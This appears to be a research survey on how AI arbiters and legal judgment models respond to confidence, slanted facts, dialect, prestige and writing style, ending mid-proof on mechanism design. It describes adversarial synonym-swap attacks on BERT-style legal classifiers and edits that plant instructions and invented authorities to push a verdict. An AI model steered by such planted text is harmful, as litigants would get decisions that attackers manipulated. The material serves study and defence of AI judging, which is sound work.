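Confidence also influences human fact-finders. In a 1978 experiment, Bonnie Erickson, Allan Lind and colleagues gave people the same courtroom testimony in two styles. The "powerless" style had more hedges, hesitations, questioning intonation and intensifiers such as "very". People found the witness more credible in the "powerful" style, which used fewer of these. Intensifiers counted against the witness, much as phrases of certainty slightly hurt answers in EMBER. Hedging also puts some groups at a greater disadvantage, because they hedge more than others.

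Later research broadly agrees. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a study of speech, text and visualization as ways of conveying uncertainty, summarises earlier findings that hedges make arguments seem less sound and their authors less credible. But readers trust descriptions of medical research more when they contain hedges, perhaps because they don't expect certainty there. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) cites evidence that listeners accurately interpret hedges as signs of what a speaker knows.

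The human graders in EMBER ignored hedges, but this doesn't show that people in general do. The graders had the reference answer, so they had no need to judge credibility, whereas jurors and arbiters have no such answer to check against.

People have one defence against false confidence. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. The researchers concluded that people judge whether a witness's confidence matches their accuracy.

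It is reasonable to trust a party less after an error it stated as certain than after an error it hedged. Suppose careful parties are wrong about 5 percent of the things they state as certain, and careless parties about 40 percent. One exposed error in such a statement then multiplies the odds that the party is careless by eight. An error in a hedged statement is much weaker evidence, because careful parties hedge when they might be wrong. If careful parties are wrong about 40 percent of their hedged statements and careless ones about 50 percent, an exposed error multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

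It is unclear whether models apply a similar penalty. The experiments on hedges and authority cues gave judges isolated answers, so the judges had no track record to consider. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* varied a source's track record by telling the model what percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly, whereas an arbiter would have to work out a party's record from the case file.

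One example from Yin and colleagues suggests that a model can identify a source as discredited without giving that fact enough weight. A model acting as judge chose an answer that cited Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on vaccines and autism. When asked to review the choice for bias, it described the paper as fraudulent and retracted, but found no bias because the answer addressed the question more directly. The example is ambiguous because the question did ask about that paper.

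A simple experiment could test this directly. The owner would blame the damp on the pipes, saying "definitely" in one version of the account and "I think" in the other, and a plumber's report in the file would show that the cause was condensation. The arbiter would then decide a separate claim that depended only on the owner's word, such as the agreement about the worktop. An arbiter that reasons like Tenney's participants would trust the owner less in the "definitely" version.

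### The arbiter's own "probably"

An award can contain hedges too. If the arbiter writes that the builder "probably" caused the damp, it may be repeating the owner's doubt or expressing its own. The difference matters to a human who signs the award, because more evidence from the owner might resolve the owner's doubt, while the arbiter's doubt may mean the case is close.

A model's hedges don't reliably show how settled its answer is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the confidence behind each hedge by asking 13 models the same questions repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the original. They then used each hedge's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the confidence behind it on others. For GPT-5, these predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on similar questions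 and 0.26 on different kinds of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's "probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a construction case than in an insurance case.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem, because models mostly give figures between 80 and 100 percent, according to earlier findings cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). Asking may even make the verdict less stable. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that had to give a confidence score with each answer were easier to talk out of that answer in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Counting how often the owner wins over repeated runs is a better measure, though the model may accept the same false certainty every time.

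## Do models that predict court rulings depend on who wrote the facts?

Most of the experiments so far used forum quarrels, quiz questions or short invented files. Research on real court cases is closer to an arbiter's work, and much of it is in a field called legal judgment prediction. A model reads a statement of facts and predicts what the court decided, such as the criminal charge, whether a state violated a human rights treaty, or which side won. Researchers compare the prediction with the actual ruling.

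These tests have a serious flaw for studying slanted accounts, because the facts usually come from the judgment itself, and the court wrote them when it already knew the result. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) describes how a typical Swiss decision sets out the facts, then the legal reasoning, then the ruling. Court clerks estimated that the facts take about 10 percent of the drafting time, or 45 percent in criminal cases. In a live dispute, nobody has done that work yet. The owner and the builder would each send their own version of the kitchen job, and the arbiter would have to decide which facts to accept before applying any rule.

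### How the facts give away the result

A judge who has rejected a claim may write that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation. A model can learn that such words predict a loss, without using the evidence. Computer scientists call this leakage, meaning that the input contains information that nobody would have when making a real prediction. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that studies based on final judgments provide no real-world evidence that AI is useful for predicting rulings, because the text includes the verdict.

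A description of the facts can still reveal the outcome after the verdict is removed. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. They used summaries of the facts written by a language model that was told to leave out the outcome. At least one of two legal experts still found language that revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Most of the prediction models did better on those claims than on the rest.

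Watson and colleagues then trained a model that used only 200 suspicious three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to". It scored 56 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51, so a model could beat them using only these phrases. The same type of model scored 62 with all 5,000 phrases.

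Deleting the 200 phrases before training lowered the full model's score only from 62.3 to 61.6. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still find useful information without them. But a language model had chosen the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with it on only 53 percent. The deletion probably missed some giveaways and removed some phrases that don't reveal the outcome. The list included "unauthorised deduction from" as a giveaway for a win, but it could just be part of the name of a claim about wages.

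The obvious remedy is to use documents written before the judgment. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and others, in which models performed worse when trained on such documents. The drop is hard to interpret because early documents lack the phrases that hint at the outcome, but may also lack facts that mattered later.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) had models infer the facts from the evidence and then predict the judgment. More accurate facts led to more accurate predictions. Cases the claimant won outright were easier than partial wins and losses, where the evidence often conflicted and the defendant's counterevidence seemed to make the facts harder to infer. A model given court-written facts therefore doesn't have to infer them, which is the hardest step in a contested dispute.

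### Swapping synonyms

Early work on the reliability of these models mostly tested the effect of individual words, not of who wrote the facts. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, Raj and Devi (2023) trained four models from the BERT family, which classify text instead of writing it, on cases from three courts. Their attack deleted each word in turn to find which ones a prediction depended on most, then replaced those words with near-synonyms to try to change the prediction. A second program checked that the new text was still similar to the old.

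The table shows the accuracy of the one model that read whole documents. For the US cases, the model predicted only the area of law, not who won.

| Training and test text | European Court of Human Rights | Supreme Court of India | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original text | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Ordinary training, attacked text | 39% | 37% | 43% |
| Training with attacked examples, original text | 84% | 72% | 78% |
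| Training with attacked examples, attacked text | 69% | 58% | 62% |

The attack turned roughly half of the model's correct predictions into errors. Raj and Devi's main proposed defence, training the model on attacked examples, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, with little effect on the model's performance on the original texts.

The swaps were meant to leave the legally relevant facts unchanged, but the test relied on a similarity score to ensure this. One printed example changes "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell", which no lawyer would write. The attack also searches for the words most likely to change each prediction, so the results show the worst case rather than the effect of ordinary rewording. A party would need many trial runs on the same model to find such words. These models are far weaker than the ones an arbitration service would use today, so the figures are mainly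 of historical interest.

### Which changes should move a ruling?

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models for two opposite faults. A model is oversensitive to wording if it changes its answer when an edit only paraphrases the story. Synonym attacks detect only this fault, so a model that always gave the same answer would pass them all and still be useless as a judge. The paper therefore also tests whether a model is insensitive to decisive facts, meaning that it keeps its old answer after an edit for which the law may require a different one, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one.

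Researchers edited criminal cases and asked GPT-5.2 which statutes applied. When an edit should have changed the answer, the model scored 0.74 for changing it, where 1 means it always did, so it seems to have missed about a quarter of the decisive changes. The true result may be worse, because their definition counts any change, even from one wrong answer to another.

When the edit should have made no difference, GPT-5.2 gave the same list of statutes less than 6 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an honest paraphrase, because the edits were deliberate attacks. They included invented legal authorities and planted instructions to reach a particular verdict, as well as distractions such as irrelevant expert opinions. A list also counted as changed if a single statute differed, and some lists might have changed between two runs of identical text.

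Chen and colleagues also built a system, LexGuard. One model argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, and a logic program then checks whether the facts they extracted meet each statute's conditions. LexGuard scored 0.84 on the decisive edits. The checking helped with both faults, but LexGuard still kept its list unchanged under attack only 26 percent of the time.

### Guilty with or without the decisive fact

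Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, give the clearest evidence that models can be insensitive to decisive facts. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In one version of each case, the facts establish the charge. In the other, one condition is changed so that the charge fails, for example because the defendant was stopping an attack or was too young to be criminally responsible. The rest of the story stays as close to the original as possible.

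To keep the wording from giving away the answer, the researchers first had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, remove sentencing details and any phrase that revealed the verdict from the court's facts. The model then looked for legal grounds on which the charge could fail and rewrote the story around one of them, without using phrases such as "not guilty". The same model checked the result for contradictions and wording that gave away the answer. Two criminal-law students independently reviewed each of the 12,564 remaining pairs, and a law professor settled the 1,492 on which they disagreed. The reviewers discarded 1,086 pairs.

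Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether the facts in each version established the charge. In 624 of the 1,147 pairs set aside for development (54 percent), its answer was yes for both versions, so the decisive change did not change the guilty verdict.

In another test, they took 1,150 cases in which the facts did establish the charge and removed some or all of those facts. The barest description was one sentence stating that the defendant was accused of the crime. The table shows how often each version of Qwen found the charge established.

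| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Original, with a fixed amount subtracted from its score for guilt | 0.2% | 34.8% | 69.4% |
| After ordinary training on the pairs | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| After editing with PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The original model convicted on a bare accusation almost as often as on the full facts. The second row shows the same model with a fixed amount subtracted from its score for guilt. With that change, it almost never convicted on the accusation alone, but still convicted in 69 percent of cases when it had all the facts. This suggests that the original score did respond to the evidence, but started so high that the evidence rarely changed the verdict. An operator could check an arbiter for this problem by submitting a claim with no supporting facts and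 seeing whether the claimant wins.

PROSE is a method for correcting this bias with a small, calculated change to the model's weights. The calculation lowers the score for guilt where the decisive condition is missing, and penalises changes that would disturb verdicts the model already gets right. Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs where the original model had found guilt in both versions. The edited Qwen judged both versions correctly in 76 percent of these pairs, and an edited GLM-4-9B, another small model, did so in 62 percent.

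Ordinary training on the pairs seemed to work much better, with Qwen judging both versions correctly in 96 percent of those same pairs. But the trained model also convicted on every bare accusation. Wang and colleagues think it may have learned to recognise how they constructed the pairs. A language model had written the new facts into the versions where the charge failed, so Qwen may have identified those versions by their style. If so, there was still leakage despite all the checks, this time from the researchers' text instead of the court's.

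### The prosecution's version

Jeong and Lee (2026) argue in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that models lean towards guilty verdicts because the facts in criminal judgments largely follow the prosecution's account, which models learn to treat as neutral. To test a remedy, they collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, of which 2,121 were acquittals. The models read a description of the facts, based on the charges, and decided whether the defendant was guilty.

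Jeong and Lee then added a defence lawyer, played by the same model with different instructions. The lawyer challenged the judge's reasoning at up to three stages: whether the act met the definition of the crime, whether something justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. The table compares this setup with a judge that followed a similar structure without a lawyer.

| Model | Acquitted defendants found guilty: no lawyer | With lawyer | Convicted defendants found not guilty: no lawyer | With lawyer |
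|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |

A defence lawyer is not a reliable remedy across models. For Qwen, the lawyer prevented about 1,440 wrongful convictions but caused about 275 wrongful acquittals. For Llama, it had the opposite effect. Among commercial models, the share of acquitted defendants whom the model found guilty fell from 77 to 62 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 60 to 58 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

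The lawyer's partisan role did affect the verdicts. On a separate set of Chinese cases, Qwen convicted 23 percent of innocent defendants with the lawyer's input and 56 percent when a neutral critic reviewed its reasoning instead. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the threshold for conviction, and they don't claim that it improves the judge's reasoning.

The results don't establish that the prosecution's wording caused the bias, because missing information could also explain it. Many of the Korean courts acquitted because the prosecution had not proved its case, and a description of the alleged facts may not reveal how weak the evidence was. A model that took the allegations as true would then convict even if the wording were neutral. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give models the same facts in both the prosecution's words and the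 defence's.

### A sympathetic defendant

One experiment did vary a defendant's portrayal separately from the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

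Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist", meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards other considerations.

A model can therefore be less affected than experienced judges by a legally irrelevant portrayal. Presentation can still influence GPT-4o, since the order of the evidence changed its ratings of guilt in the Polish criminal cases. The appeal may have been easier because it gave the model a precedent to follow, and because legal writing often warns against deciding out of sympathy. It was also a single case, and the original experiment may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

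Later models seem to behave similarly. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the pattern had held in further experiments, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In one experiment, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

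Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes *Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up paper by Posner and Saran that compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. The case concerned a passenger hurt in a road accident, and its versions differed in the law, the place and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 was right every time, so sympathy never led it to a wrong answer.

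Posner doesn't regard this as a clear advantage. In the lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Formalism also affects which kinds of slant are worth trying. Before a formalist arbiter, the kitchen owner would gain little by describing a ruined family Christmas, but could gain much more by slanting the fact the rule depends on, such as whether the builder agreed to a fixed completion date.

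### The missing experiment

Few researchers, if any, seem to have rewritten the facts of the same court case from each side and given both versions to a model. The closest test is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retelling of forum quarrels, but those quarrels had no legal rule to apply or court ruling to compare against. Other studies have used the parties' own documents, such as a 2022 study by Tippett and colleagues that predicted judicial decisions from lawyers' briefs. But opposing briefs also differ in their facts and legal arguments, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording.

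A suitable experiment could start from cases in which the parties signed a statement of agreed facts. Lawyers would write up each case twice, once as the claimant's account and once as the respondent's, and include every agreed fact in both. They would then change one decisive fact and write both accounts again. The model would judge all four versions many times, in separate conversations. The table gives invented results to show how to interpret real ones.

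| How often the claimant wins | Claimant's account | Respondent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 80% | 65% |
| One decisive fact changed against the claimant | 40% | 25% |

In this example, changing the author moves the result by 15 percentage points, and changing the decisive fact moves it by 40. A good arbiter would show a small difference between the columns and a large one between the rows. The design would measure oversensitivity to wording and insensitivity to decisive facts in the same cases. Adding the court's own statement of facts as a third column would show how much easier the usual tests are. In a final round, the lawyers could also leave out facts that hurt their side, to measure how much selective disclosure adds to the effect of wording. The cases should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't have memorized the rulings.

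The main obstacle is access to documents. Watson and colleagues note that the forms in which claimants and employers first set out their cases are still largely unavailable to researchers. An arbitration service already has both sides' submissions and the final awards, so with the parties' consent it could run much of this experiment on its own completed cases.

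## Whose way of speaking and writing costs them credibility?

Suppose the kitchen owner and the builder both describe the facts honestly and without slant, but the owner learned English as an adult and the builder has written dozens of statements for disputes like this one. The owner could still do worse in three ways. The arbiter may misunderstand the owner's account. It may understand the account but associate the owner's way of writing with traits such as carelessness or dishonesty. Or the owner may leave out something that a practised writer would include, such as the date of each complaint, because nobody has explained that it matters.

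These problems need different remedies. A better model might misunderstand less, and rewriting both accounts in the same style might hide the cues that trigger a bad association, but neither would supply a date that an account leaves out.

### Misunderstanding the account

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures how dialect affects models' understanding. The researchers used a program that applies grammatical rules to convert standard American English into six other varieties, so "She is always studying" might become "She always be studying". Three models then answered both versions of questions from three standard tests.

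On a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini answered 71.5 percent of questions correctly in standard English, 69.2 percent in African American English and 68.7 percent in Singaporean English. The headline result is a much larger loss of up to 20 percent, but it includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, so it counts answers that changed from right to wrong and leaves out those that changed from wrong to right. By this measure, the small Gemma 2B lost 21.6 percentage points on the same test in Singaporean English, although its overall accuracy was 34.1 percent in both Singaporean and standard English.

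Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied second-language English on a larger scale. Their dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions of writing requests that people had sent chatbots in Chinese. A language model wrote the versions at four levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The researchers gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

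Raising one of these skills by one level generally improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while making the model ten times larger improved it by about 0.21. Content and mechanics mattered most. The content score measures how fully a request develops its ideas, so part of its effect is probably that vague requests give the model less information, however good the writer's English is.

Both studies measure the quality of a model's answers, not whether it accepts the speaker's account. So does *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. When earlier messages gave cues about a simulated user's first language or education, some answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

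A loss of two or three points on quiz questions suggests that an arbiter would usually understand a dialect, but a dispute can depend on a small grammatical detail. In African American English, "I been told him" can mean that the speaker told him long ago. If the arbiter reads this as "I told him", it misses that the owner complained early. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models all preferred standard English when continuing text in this dialect. A model that summarises the parties' accounts might make similar corrections without anyone noticing.

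*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judge the same content inconsistently across languages, and do particularly badly in languages with little training data. So an operator who lets each party file in its own language can't assume that the arbiter will treat both accounts equally.

### One statement in two dialects

Linguists use matched-guise experiments to study the traits people associate with a dialect. Listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave the models tweets in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race.

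In one experiment, the models decided whether to convict a defendant of an unspecified crime, with a text by the defendant as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. In another, the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the models' associations with African American English.

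Training models on human feedback made their direct statements about African Americans more positive but left their associations with the dialect largely unchanged. A developer who tests only by asking a model about race would miss its prejudice against the dialect.

These results come from old models in an artificial setting. A model given only a tweet from each defendant can distinguish them only by wording, and the effect might shrink if the file also contained a contract and a repair quote.

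Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested somewhat newer models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one of each pair in African American English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated each tweet for 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and incoherence. When given one tweet at a time, the models rated the African American English version worse on nearly every trait, though most differences were small or moderate. Showing both versions together generally widened the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference grew by 52 percent. Some other Llama models did not consistently show this increase.

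That is a concern for arbitration because the arbiter normally reads both parties' accounts together. But honesty was not among the 12 traits, and a model can judge a tweet unsophisticated and still accept it as true. An operator could have the model extract each party's claims separately before comparing them, although Kondapally and colleagues did not test this.

### A complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the most direct test of how writing style affects a decision. It used 1,000 real complaints about financial companies from a US government database. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest the writer's age, education, social class and type of neighbourhood, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and the decision model Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

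Complaints written in styles that suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer did slightly better. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap in money awards. It awarded money in 8.6 percent of cases overall, and did so 0.47 percentage points more often for the college style than for the high-school style (95% CI 0.08 to 0.83). When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage, the gap between high and low social class was 0.84 points, so the lower-class styles received about 8 percent fewer awards.

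Individual complainants faced more uncertainty than these averages suggest. When the same complaint was written in two styles, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money 3.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3 percent of the time. Much of this may be noise, at least for GPT-4o-mini, which changed 2.8 percent of its decisions when Priest resubmitted identical texts from 100 complaints.

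The facts mattered far more than the style. Priest made two edited versions of each of 200 complaints. One added a documented bank error that had cost the writer money, and the other made the problem the writer's own mistake or part of the agreed terms. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the version with the bank error. In all three systems, the effect of the facts on the remedy was at least 49 times the largest style gap.

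Omitting facts may therefore hurt an inexperienced writer's case much more than bad grammar. Someone who has proof of a bank's error but doesn't know to mention it would submit a much weaker complaint. The 91.5-point difference is larger than an ordinary omission would produce, because Priest compared a very strong complaint with a very weak one. But the problem is common. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), a project that built a chatbot for Indian consumers, reports that authorities often reject complaints for going to the wrong body or not meeting legal requirements, which frequently happens because the consumer doesn't understand the law.

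Priest's results don't rule out larger effects in real disputes, because language models imitated the 36 styles and none was meant to represent an ethnic dialect or second-language English. One auditing model also flagged 3.3 percent of the rewrites for changing a fact that could affect the remedy, and another flagged 11.7 percent. Leaving out the flagged rewrites barely reduced the disagreement between styles, so changed facts probably don't explain most of it.

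### Labels, job titles and famous employers

An account can also state who someone is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested how such descriptions affect the probability a model assigns to a report it can't check. The model judged which of two urns a coloured chip had come from. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model estimated how likely the report was to be true. An estimate of 0.5 meant ignoring the report. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the model wasn't told this.

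With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Luna ignored 46 percent of reports from participants described as Black and 9 percent from those described as white. When it used a report, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, with an average estimate of 0.85 compared with 0.81. Over all reports, the average was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants. Ignoring a stranger's report may be defensible when nothing is known about their honesty, but the model should then do so equally often for everyone.

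The bias varied by model. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report and trusted Black participants slightly more, while GPT-5.6-Terra ignored white participants somewhat more often. Arnold and colleagues tried telling one model to disregard the description, but it then ignored 63 to 93 percent of reports from every group. Showing models whether each report was true over twelve rounds nearly closed the racial gap in four of five configurations. An arbiter rarely gets that feedback, so an operator might do better to remove irrelevant descriptions from the submissions, though this would not hide a writer's dialect.

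Prestige is another cue. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models short cases that differed only in the status of a person or company, and compared the results with those of earlier studies of people.

| What changed | Result in the models | Result in people |
|---|---|---|
| Employer sued for discrimination: ordinary or prestigious | Prestigious employer paid 1.6 to 3.1 times as much | 3 times as much |
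| Defendant who stole from patients: receptionist or doctor | Doctor's sentence 1.1 years longer in DeepSeek V3.1, within 0.3 years either way in three others | About 8 months longer for the prestigious job |
| Expert witness's university: Ohio State or Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points higher with Ohio State, on a 10-point scale | 1.5 points higher with the less prestigious university |

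Prestige therefore hurt the employer instead of making it more credible. Liu treats this as bias, but a court might have reasons to order a richer company to pay more, or to punish a doctor more severely for abusing patients' trust. Only the expert's university is directly relevant to a speaker's credibility, and it had little effect. With ten runs per version, differences of 0.1 to 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

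A prestigious title doesn't always make a speaker more credible. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people found empty spiritual-sounding statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. Language models mostly rated the spiritual leader as more credible, but favored the scientist when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. They seemed to give more credibility to speakers whose language fit their role. If arbiters do the same, a homeowner whose statement reads like a legal brief could lose credibility.

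### Are people any fairer?

People also judge speakers by their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker more criminal, and the speaker's alibi less trustworthy, when it was given in African American English instead of standard English. They also cite evidence that people in the criminal justice system mistranscribe or misunderstand the dialect. Nobody seems to have given human arbitrators and current models the same accounts in two dialects, so it is unclear which would be more biased.

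A documents-only procedure also changes who is at a disadvantage. It helps someone who writes well but has an accent, since the arbiter can't hear it. But someone who speaks fluently and struggles to write loses the chance to explain the dispute aloud. Replacing a hearing with an AI arbiter may therefore reduce one unfairness and increase another, even if the model is less prejudiced than a human.

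Using a model to summarise or draft a person's account for a human decision-maker creates further risks. In one task in *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, a model must summarise an asylum seeker's file in at most 100 words, including whatever bears on credibility. An officer who reads only the summary can't tell whether an apparent gap was in the original account. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that if a model drafts a witness statement and the witness later says something different in court, lawyers can use the difference to attack the witness's credibility.

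### Does writing help close the gap?

A party who writes badly can ask a language model to rewrite their text, which can reduce the effect of style. In another test, Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 500 of the complaints, in all 36 styles, into one plain and polite style before deciding them. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 percent and its social-class gap by 87 percent, and the facts still affected its decisions as strongly as before. But the same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did better. It also didn't make either system's decisions on individual complaints measurably more consistent.

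In that test, the same rewriter handled everyone's complaint. Parties who find their own assistants may get unequal help. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested on FABLE rarely copied a user's spelling and grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests with limited vocabulary tended to produce drafts with the same weaknesses. The owner who most needs help explaining the kitchen dispute may therefore get a worse statement than the builder from the same assistant.

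The choice of assistant could matter more than the writer's background. In Priest's data, the choice between the two rewriting models accounted for 47 percent of the variation in Jev's scores for a given complaint, while the consistent effects of the 36 styles accounted for only 1.6 percent.

Writing help could also shift the disadvantage to people who don't have that help. If most parties submit polished statements, an unpolished one will stand out more, just as a hedged one does when almost everyone else sounds certain. The side-by-side ratings of dialect suggest that this contrast could hurt the person who wrote the unpolished statement.

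Requiring parties to disclose AI help wouldn't necessarily make things fairer. Research cited in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that model judges give the most credit to material labelled as an expert's, less to material labelled as a person's, and the least to material labelled as a language model's. Other work cited there found that models prefer their own writing. A party who admits to using AI might therefore lose credibility, while one who hides it might gain some. Enforcing such a rule with detection software would be risky because, according to evidence discussed in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the software systematically mistakes non-native speakers' writing for AI text.

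There is little evidence on whether AI help changes results in real disputes. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Half of them described a favourable outcome when neither side had a lawyer, compared with 25.8 percent when the opponent had one. The posts can't show what the AI contributed, since people who won may be more likely to write about it and opponents may hire lawyers for harder cases. But they give no sign that using AI makes up for the other side having a lawyer.

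An arbitration service could give both parties the same drafting model and have it prompt them for dates, messages and agreements before writing anything. Each party could answer in its own language and correct the draft. This would address omissions as well as style, and the owner wouldn't need to know what to ask for.

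## Can an arbiter that cannot check reports make honesty pay?

A drafting model that asks both parties for dates and agreements helps an owner who doesn't know what to mention, but it does little about one who deliberately leaves facts out. A better arbiter wouldn't solve that problem by itself. Even a model that ignored wording, confidence and dialect would have two opposite accounts of whether the owner agreed to the laminate worktop, and would have to decide between them without being able to check either.

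Game theorists ask whether an arbiter could announce a rule for deciding cases under which the parties would do best by telling the truth. This is a different question from how well the arbiter detects lies. It belongs to mechanism design, which studies procedures for people who act in their own interest and know things the designer doesn't.

### What it takes for honesty to pay

*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the idea of incentive compatibility to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. His 1972 version required truth-telling to be each participant's best choice whatever the others did. A weaker version requires this only when the others are truthful. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

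Nobody could check every possible procedure for this property. An arbiter might, for example, ask for ten rounds of submissions, question each side in private, or discount every claim by a third. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. It holds that any result people reach in equilibrium under some procedure could also be reached under a simple one that asks each of them once for their private information and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium.

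For example, in a standard textbook case of a sealed auction with two bidders, each does best to bid half of what the item is worth to them. If the auctioneer promised to halve every bid, both could write down their true value and the same person would win at the same price.

The same reasoning applies to a dispute. Suppose that under some long procedure, a builder who had the owner's consent for laminate does best with one account, and a builder who didn't does best with another. The arbiter could replace the procedure with a two-box form, one box for consent and one for no consent, and a program that writes the account each kind of builder would have chosen. If a builder could gain by ticking the wrong box, it could also have gained by giving the other account in the long procedure, which contradicts the assumption that its own account was best. So if no simple procedure in which honesty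 is the best choice can deliver a result, no complicated procedure can either.

The principle requires the arbiter to stick to its announced rule after hearing the reports. It also guarantees only that truthful reporting is one equilibrium. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, the same procedure may have other, worse equilibria, and the participants may end up in one.

### Why words alone are not enough

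A short proof shows that an arbiter can do little when both parties know the facts, it cannot check their reports, and whatever one party wins the other loses. Let θ be the facts. Party 1 reports *m*₁, party 2 reports *m*₂, and the arbiter awards party 1 the sum *g*(*m*₁, *m*₂), which party 2 pays. Suppose that truthful reporting by both parties is an equilibrium whatever the facts are, and let θ and θ′ be any two possible states of the facts.

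If the facts are θ, party 1 must not gain by reporting θ′ while party 2 tells the truth:

*g*(θ, θ) ≥ *g*(θ′, θ)

If the facts are θ′, party 2 must not gain by reporting θ while party 1 tells the truth. Party 2 wants the award to be low, so the lie must not lower it:

*g*(θ′, θ) ≥ *g*(θ′, θ′)

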